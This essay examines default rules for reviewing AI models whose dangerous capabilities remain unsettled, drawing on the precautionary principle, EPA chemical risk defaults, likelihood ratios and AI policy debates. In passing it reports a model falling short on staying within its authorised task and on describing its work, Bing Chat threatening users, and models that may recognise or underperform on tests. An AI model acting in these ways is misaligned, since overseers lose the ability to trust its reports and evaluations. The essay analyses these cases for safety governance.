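# When Unknowns Should Trigger More Review: Default Rules for Oversight Under Uncertainty

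## Unknowns, levels of review and defaults: the background

Organisations that review new technology often have to decide about a product before anyone has established whether it is safe. For example, a reviewer at an AI company may have to decide whether a new model goes on sale on Monday. Testers have spent three weeks checking whether the model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. It managed some of the tasks and failed others, and the testers disagree about what the failures mean. The reviewer would naturally want to wait until they know more. In the meantime, whether or not anybody chooses it, the model will stay switched off, the company's own engineers will go on using it, or a few hundred customers will keep their early access.

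A company that postpones a model's release can still use the model internally. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that AI companies have many times run models internally without safeguards.

A default rule specifies what to do when the evidence does not settle a question. Under some default rules, an unverified system gets stricter review until there is enough evidence to clear it. Regulators of chemicals and food were arguing about such rules decades before anyone thought of applying them to AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from those arguments and from the courts.

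### Why a test can end without an answer

The tests in the example are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. Testers cannot reasonably ask a model to make a weapon, so they break the harmful project into steps and set tasks that stand in for those steps, such as answering questions that a working virologist would have to answer or breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. Then they compare the model's results with those of experts, or of novices who have only a search engine.

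Developers tie the results to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stricter safeguards. One threshold might be that the model can give a person with a basic science education substantial help in producing a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds of roughly this kind. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add protection before release; otherwise, ordinary safeguards are enough. This rule is hard to apply when testers cannot tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

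A model's success on a test is stronger evidence about its ability than a failure is. A model that breaks into the software is clearly able to, but a failure could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers prompted it badly, gave it too little time or gave it the wrong tools. The task may also be a poor measure of the ability in question, since answering written questions about a laboratory procedure is very different from helping a novice carry it out.

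Evaluators usually test what a model is willing to do by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. But Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might respond properly at first, then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

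These unknowns differ from a failed test, which would give the reviewer with the Monday deadline a finding to act on. OpenAI had such a finding when it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on how it described its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

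### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), noticed that people used the word "risk" both for what they could measure and for what they could not. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other "uncertainty". A fire insurer deals mostly in risk, because it cannot predict which houses will burn down this year but knows roughly how many in ten thousand will. Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. He argued that in a fully competitive market, unmeasurable uncertainty could explain profit but known odds could not, because businesses can plan for known odds.

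Both of Knight's categories, risk and uncertainty, assume that people know what might go wrong. Ignorance means that they don't. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in a study of how governments responded to early warnings, distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance with cases from the history of public health. Antibiotics in animal feed were a case of uncertainty from 1965, because scientists thought that resistance in humans was a likely result but could not put a probability on it. The hole in the ozone layer was a case of ignorance before 1974, because nobody had imagined that the refrigerant gases known as CFCs could cause one. Asbestos appears twice, because people can understand one danger of a thing quite well and not suspect another. Its dust was a known risk from 1930, but mesothelioma, a cancer that it also causes, came as a complete surprise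 as late as 1959.

In the AI example, the weapons tests address uncertainty, where the harm is known but its probability is not. They don't help with ignorance, because nobody writes a test for a harm that nobody has thought of.

Some philosophers doubt that the line between risk and uncertainty matters in practice. Dominic Roser argues that policymakers nearly always have some probability, if only a subjective one, and should use the best they have even when it is poor. He also thinks precaution can be right when probabilities are available, according to the summary in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*. By contrast, Andy Stirling, who has spent years studying scientific advice to governments, argues that experts tend to reduce unknowns to measurable risk, which encourages policymakers to present their decisions as simply following the science.

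These positions are easier to combine than they look. A reviewer can reason from a best guess of 5 per cent, provided that nobody later mistakes it for a count of past cases. A guess of 5 per cent and a measured rate of 5 per cent may justify the same bet today, but another month of testing might change them by different amounts, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to order that testing.

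An unknown here is a safety-relevant property of a system that nobody has established either way, whether because nobody has tested it or because the tests were inconclusive. The European Environment Agency warns against the common mistake of treating "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm" when nobody has done the relevant research.

### Presumptions and proof

When a person disappears and no court can find out whether they are alive, the family still needs to know who owns the house and whether the spouse may remarry. Under a long-standing rule, common-law courts treat the missing person as dead after seven years without word.

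This is a presumption, a conclusion that a process must adopt until someone shows otherwise, and presumptions are one kind of default rule. The court presumes the death without having established that it happened. If a cousin produces a letter from the missing person that arrived last month, that is a rebuttal, a showing to the required standard that the presumption does not hold in this case.

Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence and loses if it falls short. Until a person has been missing for seven years, the burden lies on whoever says the person is dead, and afterwards it lies on whoever says the person is alive. This shift requires no new information and changes only who loses if no evidence turns up.

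The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of proof. Most civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The European Environment Agency gives rough percentages for a longer scale of standards, with proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90 to 99 per cent and "scientific suspicion of risk" at 10 to 33 per cent.

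According to the agency, Sweden's 1973 chemicals law used both of those standards. The regulator had only to show a scientific suspicion that a substance was harmful. The manufacturer then had to prove it safe beyond reasonable doubt. Most of the severity of such a rule comes from the gap between the weak evidence that triggers the presumption of harm and the strong proof needed to rebut it, and a reader who asks only who bears the burden of proof will miss this.

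### Levels of review

A rule that sends unknowns to "more review" requires a review process with more than one level. The names of the levels vary by field, but a process might include levels like these.

| Level | What happens | What it would mean for the model in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | The developer tells the reviewer its plans and goes ahead | The launch takes place on Monday |
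| Light review | The reviewer checks the developer's documents for gaps | The launch slips by a few days at most |
| Heightened review | The reviewer demands new evidence and brings in specialists | Further tests come first, with limits on who uses the model meanwhile |
| Conditional approval | The system goes ahead within set limits | The company sells to vetted customers only, or blocks certain biology questions |
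| Refusal | The system does not go ahead | There is no launch |

The list mixes amounts of scrutiny (notice, light review and heightened review) with ways in which scrutiny can end (conditional approval and refusal). Heightened review is therefore a more demanding form of scrutiny, not a ban, and a system that goes through it can still receive full approval. The developer has to spend time and money and do the work of producing evidence. An objection that defeats a rule against everything unproven may therefore be weak against a rule that requires six more weeks of tests.

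A refusal to release a model can turn out to be temporary, even when the company announces it without qualification. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said it would not publicly release a Claude model named Mythos because the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs. Several months later, the company released a version of it to the public, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. Conversely, a review with no end date, or one that demands evidence nobody can produce, is effectively a refusal.

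Precautionary regulation outside AI has a similar range of responses. In its 2000 guidance, the European Commission listed options ranging from legally binding measures to recommendations for extra controls to a research project, and accepted that doing nothing is sometimes right, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. Under the guidance, a measure stays in force for as long as the data remain incomplete or inconclusive, and research is supposed to continue in the meantime.

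### False alarms and misses

Anyone who acts without the answer will sometimes act wrongly. A false alarm is treating a safe system as dangerous, and a miss is treating a dangerous system as safe. (Statisticians call them false positives and false negatives.)

| | The system is in fact safe | The system is in fact dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer treats it as dangerous** | False alarm | Correct caution |
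| **The reviewer treats it as safe** | Correct clearance | Miss |

If the evidence stays the same, a stricter pass mark reduces misses but increases false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both, and producing it is the main reason to have heightened review.

The level of review also affects how much harm a mistake does. If the company never releases a safe model, its would-be customers lose all of the model's benefits, whereas six more weeks of tests only delay those benefits by six weeks. Releasing an unsafe model can be harder to undo, because withdrawing it from sale doesn't remove what someone has already built with its help.

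The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1965 that relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because no great harm would follow if the suspicion proved wrong. He thought it would take very strong evidence to justify making people give up cigarettes, or the fats and sugar they enjoy. On this view, the right standard of proof depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. The European Environment Agency, which quotes Hill's passage, adds that the ordinary methods of epidemiology and toxicology are more prone to missing real harms than to raising false alarms, which is a reason for a reviewer to be wary of a study that found no harm.

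### Two versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to write a default for unknowns into law. An early example, Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969, let the authorities restrict an activity because it posed a risk that was not too remote, without having to show that it would cause harm. The principle has no agreed text. The OECD cites a count of at least 19 definitions, two of which come up constantly.

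The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protective measures. They may still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense, and the principle does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

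Principle 17 of the same declaration gets less attention but bears more directly on review. It calls for an environmental impact assessment, a form of heightened review, when a proposed activity is likely to have a significant adverse impact. People have to know a fair amount about an activity to judge that harm is likely, so an activity that nobody understood could go unassessed.

The second, stronger version of the precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, where 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a statement. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting, and the text is in its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if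 science has not fully established cause and effect, and the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The group complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left the victims to prove afterwards what had hurt them.

So Rio forbids using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, while Wingspread creates a duty to act and assigns responsibility for producing the evidence. Unlike Rio, Wingspread also covers damage that is neither serious nor irreversible, and it does not require measures to be cost-effective.

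If the AI company adopted Rio's wording, a sales director could not block further testing by pointing out that nobody has proved the model dangerous, but could still object that the tests cost too much. If it adopted Wingspread's, the team that wants the launch would have to produce evidence of safety, and the reviewer would have to take some precaution until the team did so.

That precaution need not be a ban, because the Wingspread statement calls for an examination of the full range of alternatives, and dropping the activity is only one of them. The more serious gap is that the statement assigns a burden of proof but doesn't set a standard of proof. If the team had to prove the model harmless beyond reasonable doubt, few capable models would launch. A more-likely-than-not standard would allow the launch of a model with a 49 per cent chance of helping to make a weapon, which would also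 be unacceptable.

Critics raise many other objections to the principle, but its supporters themselves accept that both versions apply only where there is a threat. The OECD notes that the principle is not meant for hypothetical effects or imaginary risks, and the European Commission's guidance requires "reasonable grounds for concern" before anyone invokes it. An untested property with no sign of trouble may therefore not trigger either version. Regulators who want an unknown alone to trigger more review have to write that into the rule.

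## Why every review process has a default

A company's release policy might cover what happens when a model passes or fails its tests, but not what happens when the results are inconclusive. The policy still has a default for that case, even if the people who wrote it believe they left the question open.

1. A decision falls due.
2. The evidence does not settle it.
3. Something happens to the system anyway.
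4. So the process has a default, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

The argument still holds if the reviewer cancels the Monday deadline, because postponement is itself one of the things that can happen under step 3. The effect of waiting depends on the system, since it keeps a new drug out of pharmacies but lets farmers go on spraying a pesticide they have used for thirty years.

Step 2 holds even for a reviewer who decides by probability. A statistician might object that the reviewer always has some rough probability in mind and can choose whatever has the best expected result, so the evidence always settles the matter. This is partly right, but when the evidence is thin, the decision depends mostly on the probability the reviewer started with. Two reviewers who start at 1 per cent and 20 per cent can read the same inconclusive test and reach opposite decisions. The starting probability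 then acts as a default, and somebody has to pick it.

Step 3 is hard to deny, because on Tuesday customers either have the model or they don't. Step 4 is the weak point. Every case has some outcome, but it doesn't follow that the outcome is always the same, and a rule ought to be the same from one case to the next. A board that judges each system on its merits might say that it has no default, because it holds some unverified systems back and lets others through, with reasons each time.

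If those reasons come from evidence about the system, then the evidence did settle the case by the board's own standard, and the argument doesn't apply. That leaves the cases where the evidence ran out and the board decided anyway, perhaps because its members are cautious people or because the sales director was in the room. Nobody could have stated such a pattern in advance. Even so, the board needs some fallback for the days when judgment produces nothing, because its members split evenly or never get to the file. (When the justices of the US Supreme Court divide equally, the lower court's judgment stands.)

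A review process always produces some outcome for unknowns, so having no default isn't an option. The board is right that a process can still lack a consistent policy on them. It also doesn't follow from this argument that the default should be strict.

### Default options in chemical risk assessment

The people who estimate cancer risks for the US government have argued about defaults for more than forty years, because their evidence rarely settles the question they have to answer. In a typical study, researchers give rats large doses of a chemical and count the tumours. Such studies can detect tumour rates between about 1 and 50 per cent. Regulators worry about risks as small as one in a million, at the much lower doses people breathe or drink, and no laboratory could keep enough rats to measure such small risks directly.

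Somebody therefore has to assume a shape for the part of the curve that nobody can observe. Suppose that 10 per cent of rats develop tumours at a dose of 100 units. If risk falls in proportion to dose, one extra rat in every 10,000 will develop tumours at 0.1 units. If the body can cope with the chemical up to some threshold, 0.1 units may cause none. The result at 100 units is consistent with both assumptions.

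The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assumes proportionality unless there is adequate evidence for something else. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called this kind of assumption a "default option". The committee defined it as the option that, under the agency's policy, appears to be "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary". It wanted agencies to fix these assumptions in advance so that officials could not adjust them for each chemical to get the answer they liked.

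In 1994, another committee examined the low-dose assumption in the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* and found that it rests on both science and policy. The scientific basis is that data and theory give the straight line substantial support, no rival has enough support to displace it for most carcinogens, and it produces higher risk estimates than most of its plausible rivals. The policy basis is a judgment that an agency should choose a cautious model when it doesn't know which one is right. The higher estimates are a reason to use the straight line only if the agency accepts that judgment, which toxicology can't establish.

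The committee concluded that choosing defaults, or choosing to have none, is a policy decision. Guidelines that left policy out could only list the scientifically plausible options, which would not help an official much in setting a limit.

The committee's members then failed to agree on what the policy should be. In an appendix to the National Academies report, Adam Finkel argued for "plausible conservatism", which means choosing scientifically supported models that are unlikely to understate the risk badly. In an opposing appendix, Roger McClellan and Warner North wanted assessments to make full use of current science and objected to a larger role for cautious value judgments. *Default and Inference Options* (Wilson, 1998) later described a continuing split among risk analysts. Some wanted "hard" defaults that policy sets and only a substantial body of evidence can displace, while others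 wanted defaults based on scientific consensus.

McClellan and North's position is attractive when one model is better supported, but it helps much less when several fit the data about equally well and the agency still has to publish a number. The agency also has no neutral default to fall back on. A third committee observed in the National Academy of Sciences' *Science and Decisions* (2009) that any set of defaults reflects a value judgment about overestimates and underestimates, even one that treats the two as equally bad.

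### Judging each chemical on its merits

EPA itself moved towards the case-by-case position in its 2005 cancer guidelines. Under them, the agency would first analyse all the relevant information about a chemical and use a default only if a gap remained, whereas it had previously started from defaults.

The National Academy of Sciences committee supported looking hard at the data, but it worried about where a policy of looking at everything first could lead. Assessors might have to retrieve thousands of studies for one chemical, many of them of little use. Anyone who disliked a default could reopen it in every assessment, and EPA would have to show that existing science did not justify a different assumption. During that work, a chemical already on the market stays there. The committee had not yet seen EPA reconsider its general defaults wholesale. Still, the case shows how looking at everything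 first can amount to a lenient default for whatever is already in use.

One committee member raised a further objection that applies well beyond chemicals. EPA was contrasting defaults with "data", as though defaults were based on no information, when most of them summarise a great deal of information about other chemicals. Rejecting a default because of a single study of one substance means preferring a small body of evidence to a large one. That may be right, but it needs to be justified.

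A default that never allowed exceptions would be just as bad. The 1994 National Academies committee wanted EPA to depart from its defaults when the science justified it, and complained that the agency had never said clearly what evidence would be enough. Two of its cases show how a departure can succeed or fail.

EPA's default was to treat a substance that causes cancer in animals as a danger to people. Several chemicals, along with unleaded gasoline, cause kidney tumours in male rats. Researchers found that the chemicals bind to a protein, which then builds up and damages the kidney. Male rats make a lot of this protein, while humans make no detectable amount. EPA wrote specific criteria for recognising such chemicals, put the criteria through outside review, and stopped counting those tumours as evidence of human risk. The solvent trichloroethylene causes liver tumours in mice, and its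 defenders also proposed a mechanism to which humans might be much less sensitive. EPA kept the default for trichloroethylene because its scientific advisers judged that mechanism "plausible but unproven" in 1987.

Departures from a default can also go wrong. EPA cut its risk estimate for methylene chloride, another solvent, to roughly a ninth of the earlier figure after research on how the body breaks it down. A later analysis that accounted for uncertainty in the new model's inputs suggested that an agency that wanted to remain cautious should have raised the estimate.

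The National Academy of Sciences committee proposed that EPA replace a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior", a standard it compared to proof beyond reasonable doubt. An alternative that was only about as plausible as the default would appear beside the official estimate without replacing it. This demanding test makes most sense when a large body of evidence supports the default, and little sense when an agency adopted the default for convenience.

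### The default for untested chemicals

EPA also relied on unwritten assumptions. The 2009 committee pointed out that nobody can finish a risk assessment without filling every gap in it somehow. For instance, an analyst who knows nothing about how two variables are related will often treat them as independent. This is an assumption even though it doesn't feel like one, because it sets the correlation at exactly zero when it could be anything from minus one to one.

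The most important unwritten assumption was that chemicals nobody had tested properly posed no risk worth regulating. The National Academy of Sciences committee found that EPA's programmes for air, drinking water and hazardous waste sites treated these chemicals this way, with few exceptions. No official had to decide that they were safe. A chemical without adequate cancer studies gets no potency figure, so it adds nothing when an assessor totals the risks at a waste site.

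For harms other than cancer, the procedure could even be more lenient when less was known about a chemical. EPA divides the dose that seems safe in animals by a series of factors, one for each kind of uncertainty, up to a combined maximum of 3,000. If the gaps in the data called for more than that, the agency set no safe dose, so a very uncertain chemical got no limit while a moderately uncertain one got a strict limit.

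EPA is a real example of the four-step argument. It had spent decades defending cautious defaults for the chemicals it assessed, but it had a lenient default for the much larger number it didn't assess. The lenient default affects even companies that are trying to do the right thing, because a manufacturer that replaces a well-studied hazardous chemical with an unstudied one appears to have reduced the risk to zero.

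For an untested chemical, the committee suggested starting from the spread of potencies among tested chemicals, including the chance that a chemical has no effect, and narrowing the range with whatever is known about the new chemical's structure. It did not propose treating every untested chemical as a poison. It expected the full system to take 10 to 20 years to build. It also noted that the method could be biased, because scientists may have chosen chemicals for testing that already looked suspicious, in which case untested chemicals are safer on average than tested ones.

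### A default in numbers

Congress set a strict default for missing information in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. When EPA limits pesticide residues in food, it must apply an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children, partly because the data about them may be incomplete. The margin applies to harms that occur only above a threshold level of exposure. EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children.

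If a pesticide has no observed effect on rats at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, assessors by convention divide that dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others.

| Step | Daily limit per kilogram of body weight | For a child of 15 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| No observed effect in rats | 10 mg | |
| After the usual hundredfold margin | 0.1 mg | 1.5 mg |
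| After the extra tenfold margin for children | 0.01 mg | 0.15 mg |

The last two rows are based on the same knowledge about the pesticide. If the manufacturer produces reliable studies showing that the young are no more sensitive than adults, the limit can return to 0.1 milligrams. Missing data can therefore be enough to keep the limit strict, even without any sign that the pesticide harms children. Neither the Rio nor the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle goes that far.

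EPA often lifted this presumption. According to the National Academy of Sciences, it found the tenfold factor unnecessary in 48 of 59 cases. Manufacturers may have done the studies, or EPA may have been too easily satisfied, but the count alone doesn't show which. Data can also justify reducing the older hundredfold margin. EPA reduced the margin for boron from 100 to 66 after researchers measured how quickly the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women clear boron.

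### Risks on both sides

A strict default rests on the assumption that restriction is the cautious choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked that assumption in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people. A regulator who holds back a drug for more trials leaves patients untreated. Because restrictions can also cause serious harm, a principle that forbids any step that might do so rules out both the activity and its restriction, leaving no permitted option. Sunstein thought people find guidance in the principle only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

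The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that this objection defeats the principle only when its details are left unspecified. Anyone who applies it has to say how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of harm is needed, and what the remedy is. Steel adds a consistency test, which is that the same standard of harm and evidence must not rule out the remedy. Suppose the trigger is a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. Unchecked warming may meet it and a carbon tax probably doesn't, so the principle recommends the tax without also forbidding it.

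Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limited the precautionary principle to certain situations. Borrowing from John Rawls, he argued that people may reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could realistically lead to outcomes they could not accept. These conditions avoid the paralysis Sunstein described, but the principle would often not apply to a permanent ban on a capable model, because people who hope that AI will cure diseases care a great deal about the gains.

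Precaution supports a default of review better than a default of refusal, because people lose much less by waiting. If a medical model would save 100 lives a year, refusing it means 100 avoidable deaths every year, while holding it for six weeks means about 12 in total. Those 12 deaths are still serious, and Sunstein's objection remains a good reason for whoever writes the rule to count them, along with the time specialists could have spent on a more dangerous system. But the objection no longer shows that precaution contradicts itself, since six weeks of tests will seldom cause a catastrophe. There are exceptions, such as a model that defenders need immediately to stop a cyberattack. The objection also applies in full if the review has no end.

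### The case for freedom to innovate

Some people accept that a default is unavoidable but want the opposite one. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that the law should treat innovation as innocent until proven guilty and deal with most harms after they appear, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection.

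Thierer's best argument is that engineers learn how things fail, and how to make them safer, by using them. A regulator who demands proof of safety first prevents the experience that would supply the proof. Review before release can also miss harms that nobody has imagined, so Thierer objects that precaution lets through real dangers as well as blocking imaginary ones.

Thierer adds that the harm done by refusing permission is hard to see, because nobody can count the products that inventors never built. Permission requirements also raise barriers to entry, which hurts newcomers most. Strict rules tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the US government had never updated 68 per cent of federal regulations.

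The argument from learning is strong for a faulty recommendation system or a clumsy chatbot. It depends on failures that people can see, trace to their cause and survive. Thierer largely accepts this. He allows strict controls where harm would be irreversible or catastrophic, among other conditions, and puts autonomous weapons in that class. But he says critics must prove a risk by proper analysis before restricting anything. Nobody knows whether the half-tested model belongs with the chatbots or the weapons, so his default would release it and allow strict controls only after someone had proved they were needed from the start.

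Thierer objects mainly to rules that require an inventor to rule out every theoretical harm. A limited release to vetted customers, with testers watching, is closer to the trial and error he favors. His objection applies to such a release mainly because it adds delay and expense, and because large companies can more easily pay for tests.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The same disagreement arose in AI policy. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and insisted that regulation be based on empirical evidence. That year, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk if they pursue "highly committal" measures against it. While that evidence is missing, they would fund research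 into how much risk AI adds to what already exists, and plan which policies would suit which future conditions.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence will not arrive by itself, because companies control much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise businesses against writing down the dangers their engineers notice, because those records may be used in court. If governments won't regulate until they have evidence, and companies won't disclose evidence until they are regulated, the wait can last indefinitely.

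Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They want governments to pursue 15 measures that would produce the missing evidence, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

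The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and co-authors also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, but didn't say what regulators should do about them. The groups differ mainly over whether these measures should be compulsory. Casper and colleagues argue persuasively that making a company register a harmless model does very little harm. Their argument is weaker for independent risk assessments, which cost far more than filling in a form, although they note that the leading developers have already promised to do them.

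All 15 of their measures produce information, but none makes a model's release depend on what the information shows, which is the point that matters most for a default. A developer could register a model, assess it, report an inconclusive result and still release it. A rule that holds the model until the result is clearer restricts what the developer may do, so by their own distinction it needs a further argument.

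*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, moved towards favouring policies that produce evidence. Its working group included Fei-Fei Li, one of Bommasani's co-authors. The group wanted policymakers to count simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. In the meantime, it favoured disclosure by developers, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and an incident-reporting system.

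The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report describes ways to manage risk in the meantime and leaves the choice of policy to governments. The dilemma is milder when acting early means six more weeks of tests rather than a permanent rule.

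## Telling an unknown from evidence of danger

Holding a model back because nobody has tested it is different from suspecting that it is dangerous. Evidence of danger is an observation that is more likely if a system is dangerous than if it is safe. A missing test is not an observation of the system, so it normally doesn't change the estimated probability of danger, but it can still be a good reason for more review.

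### What a clean result is worth

Suppose experience with similar systems suggests a 10 per cent chance that a new one is dangerous. A test for danger gives false alarms on 5 per cent of safe systems. How much a clean result lowers the 10 per cent estimate depends on the share of dangerous systems the test catches. The figures below are for a batch of 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe.

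| | Test that catches 60 per cent | Test that catches 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems with a clean result | 40 | 5 |
| Safe systems with a clean result | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 40 in 895, about 4.5 per cent | 5 in 860, about 0.6 per cent |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 60 in 105, about 57 per cent | 95 in 140, about 68 per cent |

A system that skips the test stays at 10 per cent.

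The general method uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. The weaker test gives a clean result to 40 per cent of dangerous systems and 95 per cent of safe ones, so the ratio is 40/95, or about 0.42. The reviewer turns the starting probability into odds and multiplies:

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger beforehand × likelihood ratio

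A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.42 gives odds of 0.047, or a probability of about 4.5 per cent. For the stronger test the ratio is 5/95, and the same steps give 0.6 per cent.

An observation is evidence of danger if its ratio is above 1 and evidence of safety if it is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is evidence of neither, however dramatic it sounds. The blogger nostalgebraist applied roughly this standard to Anthropic's safety report on its Claude 4 Opus model, by asking whether the company would have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive. If it would have, those findings shouldn't reassure anyone.

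The same numbers show why an untested system may be worth testing. Before running the stronger test, the reviewer can work out that about 86 per cent of such systems will get a clean result, which lowers the estimate to 0.6 per cent, and the other 14 per cent will set off the alarm, which raises it to 68 per cent. The weighted average of those two estimates is still 10 per cent, so the reviewer has no reason to expect bad news but can expect to be much better informed. Whether that is worth six weeks also depends on how much harm the delay and the possible mistakes would do.

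### Five situations

People use words like "unproven" and "unverified" for at least five different situations, which call for different changes to the estimate and different kinds of review.

| What the reviewer knows | Effect on the estimated probability of danger | Review that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the system | None | A test |
| A test gave an unclear result | None, or a move in either direction, depending on why it was unclear | A sharper or larger test |
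| A weak test came back clean | A modest fall | A different test that catches more |
| A test came back clean, but the model may have recognised it or held back | Usually a smaller fall than the test seems to justify, and perhaps none | More realistic tests, observation of real use, inspection of the model's internals |
| Somebody noticed a warning sign that nobody can explain | A rise, which is larger if safe systems rarely show the sign | An investigation of the sign itself |

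The starting figure for an untested system usually comes from comparable systems. If the new model is far more capable than its predecessors, that is a reason to start higher, because somebody has observed the capability. Raising the figure further because the test is missing would be a mistake, and the error would remain after the test was run. A reviewer who moved from 10 to 30 per cent for that reason would end up at 2.2 per cent after a clean result from the stronger test, instead of 0.6 per cent, without having learned anything that justified the difference.

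When a result is unclear, the reviewer needs to know why. If the testing server crashed halfway through, and safe and dangerous models were equally likely to crash it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the crash is not evidence of danger. But if a model completes half of a set of difficult biology tasks, that is some evidence of ability, because a model with no relevant ability would seldom get that far. Anthropic (2026) described its biology results as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to support a strong argument that the risk was high.

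Repeating a weak test after a clean result may add no information, because the same 40 dangerous systems may pass every time, perhaps because the test never covers what they do wrong. In that case, a different test of only moderate quality would be more useful. If each dangerous system instead had a fresh 60 per cent chance of being caught on every run, a second clean result would lower the probability that the system is dangerous from 4.5 to about 1.9 per cent.

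### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written biology tests can't show how much a model would help a novice in practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates and all with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 participants access to leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could search the internet but not use AI.

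The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. They also took a short course on using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

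The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The researchers reported no significant difference.

The interval contains every effect reasonably compatible with the data, including AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and AI more than doubling it, so "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it, a ratio of 2.25. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative benefit they expected. It did show that their absolute figures were far too high, since 73 of the 77 people with AI failed to finish. A tenfold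 increase in success would also be very hard to reconcile with the results.

The trial was inconclusive mainly because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, at the success rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

Those figures can go straight into a likelihood ratio. If AI doubles the odds, a trial like this one misses the effect 64 per cent of the time. If AI makes no difference, and the trial has the usual 5 per cent rate of false alarms, it finds nothing 95 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 0.67, so someone who had given a doubling a 10 per cent chance, with no effect as the only alternative, should come down to about 7 per cent. (This uses only the fact that the result was not significant. The detailed results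 carry more information.)

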